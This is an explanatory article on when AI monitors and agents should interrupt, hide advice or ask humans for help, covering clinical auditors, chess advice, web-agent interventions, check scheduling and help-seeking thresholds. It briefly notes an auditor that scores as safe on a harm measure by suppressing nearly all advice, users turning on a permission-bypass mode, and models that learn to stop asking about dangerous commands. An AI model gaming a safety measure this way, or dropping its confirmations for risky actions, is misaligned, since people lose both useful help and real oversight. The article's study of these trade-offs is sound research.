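| | Clinician alone | With all the AI's advice | With suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nashville, discharge | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Boston, discharge | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.917 |
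| Nashville, triage | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Boston, triage | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.811 |

Suppression prevented most or all of the damage from the model's advice on discharge, where clinicians were better than the model, but the result was better than the clinician working alone only in Nashville. For triage, where the model was better, suppression removed part of the benefit of the model's advice.

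The loss was larger with an artificial model that gave the right answer 95% of the time. In Nashville's triage data, showing all the model's advice raised the clinicians' score from 0.772 to 0.941, but the best auditor reduced it to 0.842. With another auditor, the score was the same as for clinicians alone, presumably because that auditor hid nearly all the advice that would have changed a decision. Such an auditor can appear safe on a measure of harmful advice while making the assistant useless.

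Real clinicians would also notice that advice sometimes didn't appear. Brown and colleagues suggest that clinicians might start ignoring a tool that gives advice only part of the time, or trust it more because they assume any advice they see has passed a check. If the auditor then became less accurate as the patient population changed, that extra trust would make its misses more harmful. The simulation couldn't test either response because its rules for accepting advice stayed the same.

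A tool can hide its conclusion and still show the evidence behind it. On Jain and colleagues' 280 difficult sentences, removing the verdict and reasoning but keeping the quotations gave better results than showing everything or nothing, at least until people had more practice. A hospital tool could similarly hide an uncertain risk score but still point out the abnormal blood result that contributed to it.

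## Chess and web browsing: choosing when to interrupt

Even a monitor that hides doubtful advice needs a rule for when the rest is worth an interruption. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which programmers needed 10–15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30–60 minutes during work on architecture or security. In the worked example, the monitor raised 140 alerts to prevent a net 12.1 errors. If each alert took ten minutes away from work, almost two hours would be lost for each error prevented. At one minute per alert, the loss would be about 12 minutes.

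How much an interruption disrupts people depends partly on when it comes. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, gave 15 professional developers a tool that offered suggestions about code quality during five days of ordinary work. The developers opened 52% of the 155 offers that appeared just after a commit, when they had saved a finished piece of work. They opened 31% of the 39 offers that appeared after they had rejected an AI edit, and actively dismissed 62%.

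The offers also differed in content, so timing may not explain the whole gap. Opening a suggestion doesn't mean it was useful, and only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable. The developers took 45 seconds on average to respond to code in chats the tool had started, compared with 101 seconds in chats they had started themselves. Kuo and colleagues take the faster responses as a sign that well-timed suggestions fit the developers' thinking, but the developers may have started chats about harder problems, or looked less carefully at code they hadn't asked for.

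Waiting for a commit works for advice about untidy code, but a warning about a command that deletes a database can't wait.

### Good advice that a beginner can't follow up

Correct advice given at a good moment can still hurt a person who doesn't know how to continue from it. Chess is convenient for studying this because engines such as Stockfish play far better than people, and websites hold billions of games by players with known ratings. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) used such games to work out which move would help a particular player most.

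Suppose a player has two promising moves. One sacrifices a piece and wins by force, but only if the player then finds five exact moves in a row. The other trades queens and leads to a simple endgame with an extra pawn, which a perfect opponent could hold to a draw. A win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0.

A beginner who finds each exact move 70% of the time will find all five only 17% of the time. Otherwise the beginner is a piece down and scores 0.2 on average. A strong player finds each move 98% of the time. With invented but plausible scores for the other moves, the expected results are:

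| | Perfect play | Strong player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Queen trade | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Player's own choice | | 0.65 | 0.45 |

An engine would recommend the sacrifice to both players. This advice would help the strong player, but the beginner would do worse than with no advice and should trade queens instead.

The monitor induced this error even though the advice was right and the player followed it. In the formula for errors prevented, the failure would show up only in the last term, the rate of correct repair.

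### How the program picks a move and a moment

The calculation needs a model of how players of a given strength choose moves and how they fare afterwards. Narayanan and colleagues trained one neural network to do both, using 256 million positions from the website Lichess. Given a position and a rating, the network estimates how likely a player is to choose each legal move and how the game will end if players of that rating continue from there.

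For each legal move, the program then calculates:

gain = expected score after the move, if the player continues as usual − expected score if the player chooses alone

The program suggests the move with the largest gain over the player's likely choice. If it can intervene only once, it should do so at the position where this gain is largest. If it can intervene more often, it does so whenever the gain exceeds a threshold, and a higher threshold means fewer interruptions.

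In a live game, the program must decide whether to help before it is clear whether a better opportunity will come. If helping now would add 0.05 to the expected score, and there is a 30% chance of a later position where help would add 0.20, waiting is worth 0.06, slightly more than helping now. Choosing when to help is an *optimal stopping problem*. Narayanan and colleagues describe it but leave the solution to later work, so their experiments mainly test which move to suggest.

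### Simulated players and real ones

In simulations, the researchers compared the network's suggestions with Stockfish's at 100,000 random positions for each of five ratings from 800 to 2400. The network then played both sides to the end of the game 64 times from each resulting position. Its suggestions beat Stockfish's at every rating, by over 2% for players rated 800 but only about 0.3% for those rated 2400. The comparison favours the network's suggestions because the same network played out the games.

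The researchers also simulated whole games with repeated interventions. For players rated 800, the network's suggestions did better than Stockfish's even when the program took over half of the moves. For players rated 2400, they did better only when it took over no more than about 5% of the moves. Beyond that, Stockfish's moves were better, because a player who gets frequent help no longer continues like an unaided human. The program can safely recommend the sacrifice if it will be there to find the five exact moves.

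For the human experiment, Narayanan and colleagues recruited 20 players through local chess clubs. Seven were rated 800–1600, six 1600–2000 and seven 2000–2400. Each played 30 games against the network, 600 in total. Every game started just after the software had made one move for the player, which was either a typical human move, Stockfish's choice or the network's choice. The player played the rest of the game without help.

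Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the network's move than after either of the others. In the lowest-rated group, the advantage over Stockfish's move exceeded 35%. For players rated above 2000, the network's and Stockfish's moves worked equally well.

These gains are much larger than those in the simulations because the researchers used only positions where the network predicted an advantage of at least 20% over both alternatives. With random positions, they might have needed tens of thousands of games to detect a difference. The network had predicted the same advantage at every level, so it underestimated the benefit for weak players and overestimated it for strong ones. Earlier work had also found strong players harder to model.

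The average advantage over Stockfish in the random positions was at most 2.5%, so if the network's predictions are right on average, no more than about one position in eight can offer an advantage of 20% or more. A program that interrupted only in those positions would leave even a beginner alone most of the time.

The experiment also treated every intervention as heeded, since the software made the move itself. It therefore doesn't show whether players would refuse a modest queen trade when they hope to attack, or accept it more readily than a sacrifice they don't understand.

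Players who win more games with the program's help may learn less. In simulated games with players rated 800, the program intervened disproportionately often when the opponent's king was exposed, perhaps because beginners need help to finish an attack. But a beginner who gets that help every time has less reason to learn to finish an attack alone. Narayanan and colleagues measured only the result of the current game, so their results don't show whether players learned less.

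The same approach could be useful outside chess, for example to avoid recommending a therapist to someone who can't afford one. But few fields have anything like 256 million recorded decisions with known outcomes.

### Predicting when a user will step in

When a web agent clicks and types in a browser on a user's behalf, the user is the one who intervenes. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people who each used an agent for 20 tasks, such as finding a flight or comparing used cars. Users could pause the agent or take over at any step. They did so to correct mistakes, add preferences they hadn't mentioned, and get the agent past obstacles such as captchas.

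The researchers sorted the users by how often and how late they stepped in, how much they did themselves and whether they then gave control back:

- **Hands-off** users hardly ever stepped in.
- **Hands-on** users stepped in often and passed control back and forth.
- **Collaborative** users made brief corrections, usually earlier in the task, and then let the agent continue.
- **Takeover** users stepped in rarely and late, and usually finished the task themselves.

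The researchers set the number of groups at four, and with only 20 people the boundaries are uncertain.

They then trained models to predict, before each of the agent's actions, whether the user would step in. They report that training improved accuracy by 61.4–63.4%, which is the gain in percentage points over the same models before training. The published rates imply these counts for a test set of 251 steps, in which users stepped in at 37:

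| | Accuracy | Interventions predicted | Needless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asking the user | 85.3% | 0 of 37 | 0 |
| Gemma 27B, untrained | 23.9% | 34 of 37 | 188 |
| Gemma 27B, trained | 85.3% | 8 of 37 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and reasoning | 64.1% | 21 of 37 | 74 |

The untrained model would have asked the user at nearly every step, so most of its improvement came from asking less. After training, it was exactly as accurate as a rule of never asking, and it missed 29 of the 37 interventions.

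Accuracy is a poor measure here because users let most steps pass without intervening, so Guo and colleagues also used a timing score. It rewards a prompt at the right step and penalises early prompts by how early they are. The trained model scored 0.303, and Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model with no special training, scored 0.293.

Compared with the trained Gemma model, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted 13 more interventions but produced 66 more needless prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro is therefore preferable only if missing an intervention is more than about five times as bad as a needless prompt.

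### What a usefulness rating leaves out

Guo and colleagues put trained models into a browser extension that prompts users only when they seem likely to want to step in. They invited the original 20 participants to try it, and four did. On average, these four rated it 26.5% higher than the earlier version on six questions about matters such as effort, control and speed.

The rating doesn't show whether the agent completed more tasks correctly, how many mistakes the user missed or how much time anyone saved. The study had no comparison group, and the four participants had already used the earlier version, so practice may have improved their scores. People who like a tool may be more willing to return for a second study. People also like getting fewer prompts whether or not the right ones remain, as the popularity of bypass mode among Claude Code users suggests.

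A larger study with the same design would still have a problem, because the model learns when people step in, which isn't always when they should. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands, so a model that learned from them would learn not to ask about such commands.

### Spacing checks to save time

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, schedule checks to minimise the total time a task takes. Each check takes a little time, but without one the agent may build on an early mistake, and the user must later find it and have the agent redo everything that followed. The method calculates the fastest schedule from the agent's error rate at each step and the time needed to check, diagnose and redo work, working backwards from the end of the task.

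One of the test tasks, image editing, had 12 steps of about ten seconds each, and the agent got each step right 91% of the time. The chance of a mistake in the first six steps is 1 − 0.91⁶, or 43%. Catching the mistake halfway avoids redoing the last six steps, which take 60 seconds. A halfway check therefore saves about 26 seconds on average, before subtracting the time the check takes. With an agent that gets 99% of steps right, the check saves only 3.5 seconds and may not be worthwhile.

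In an experiment with 48 people, scheduled checks reduced the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, compared with checking only at the end. The checks shortened the task by about 29% when the mistake came early but lengthened it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. About 81% of participants preferred the scheduled checks.

Every run in the time comparison contained a mistake, so the 13.5% time saving applies to runs where something has gone wrong. On a run with no mistakes, extra checks only add time. The method also assumes that a user who checks will notice a mistake, but in Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials, even though they knew they were there to review the agent's work. Because the method accounts only for time, it would need a separate rule for actions such as sending money, where the user should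 check even if the agent is nearly always right.

### A threshold for asking for help

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, start from a limit on missed help and look for the policy that asks least often. Help might come from a person, a database or a stronger model. The problem is:

minimise P(the agent asks for help)

subject to P(the agent acts alone | help would have improved the result) ≤ ε

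Here ε is the share of useful help that the user is willing to miss, where help is useful only if it would have improved the outcome. If the agent is wrong and the helper would be wrong too, acting alone doesn't count as a miss.

The best policy is a threshold rule. Let *v* be the probability that help would improve the result, given the task and the agent's own draft answer. The agent asks for help whenever *v* is above a threshold τ, which is set to keep misses within ε. When *v* equals τ, it may have to choose at random whether to ask. The proof relies on the fact that if all requests count equally, the agent should ask where help is most likely to improve the result.

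For example, take 100 tasks of three kinds:

| | Tasks | Chance that help matters | Tasks where help matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Medium | 30 | 30% | 9 |
| Easy | 50 | 10% | 5 |

If ε is 20%, the agent must get help in 24 of the 30 tasks where help matters. It asks about all the hard tasks and about 27 of the medium ones, for a total of 47 requests. If ε is 10%, it must get help in 27 of the 30, so it also has to ask about 20 easy tasks, which brings the total to 70, about 50% more.

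The chess program uses a similar rule, but it starts with a fixed number of interventions and places them where they should help most. Penda instead set AI Consult's alert thresholds by judgement.

### Learning the threshold in use

A real agent doesn't know *v*, so Kiyani and colleagues replace it with an estimated score and adjust the threshold as cases come in. The agent asks for help whenever the score reaches the threshold. Below it, the agent still asks at random in a small share of cases, often 10%, because it can learn whether help is useful only by getting it. The threshold drops when one of these random requests turns out to have been useful, and rises slightly when help was useful in a case above the threshold.

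This procedure's guarantee holds for any sequence of tasks, however poor the score is, but it is loose. With 10% random requests and a typical step size of 0.05, the guaranteed limit on the miss rate, at 95% confidence, is 69 percentage points above the target after 1,000 cases where help mattered, and about 6 points above it after 100,000. In the researchers' tests, however, the miss rate settled near its target.

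Those tests covered medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and mathematics, with three models from 2024 and 2025. On their own, the models judged their need for help badly. In mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked for help on 65% of problems, although help made the difference on only 4%. In diagnosis, Qwen 2.5 7B asked in 23% of cases and missed 71% of those where help would have mattered, compared with the 77% it would have missed by asking at random at the same rate.

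The threshold method, using a score learned from the task's text, asked for help less often than the model itself did in all 12 combinations of task and model. The researchers set each target miss rate to the model's own, which ranged from 11% to 71%, so these comparisons show fewer requests for help but not fewer misses. A user could set a stricter target and accept more requests.

The rule also assumes that help either matters or doesn't, and that every request is an equal burden. It gives a missed chance to prevent a death the same weight as a missed chance to correct a table. It doesn't account for alert fatigue, since it treats the tenth request a person receives in a day as no more of a burden than the first. The mathematics tests used another AI model as the "expert", so they did not test any of this with human helpers.

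The rule also counts bad help as no worse than a wasted request. In the diagnosis test, extra clinical information corrected 10.6% of Qwen's answers, but its overall accuracy fell from 37.4% to 36.9%, so the information must have turned about 11% of its answers from right to wrong. An agent could stay within its limit on missed help and still make more mistakes than if it had never asked.
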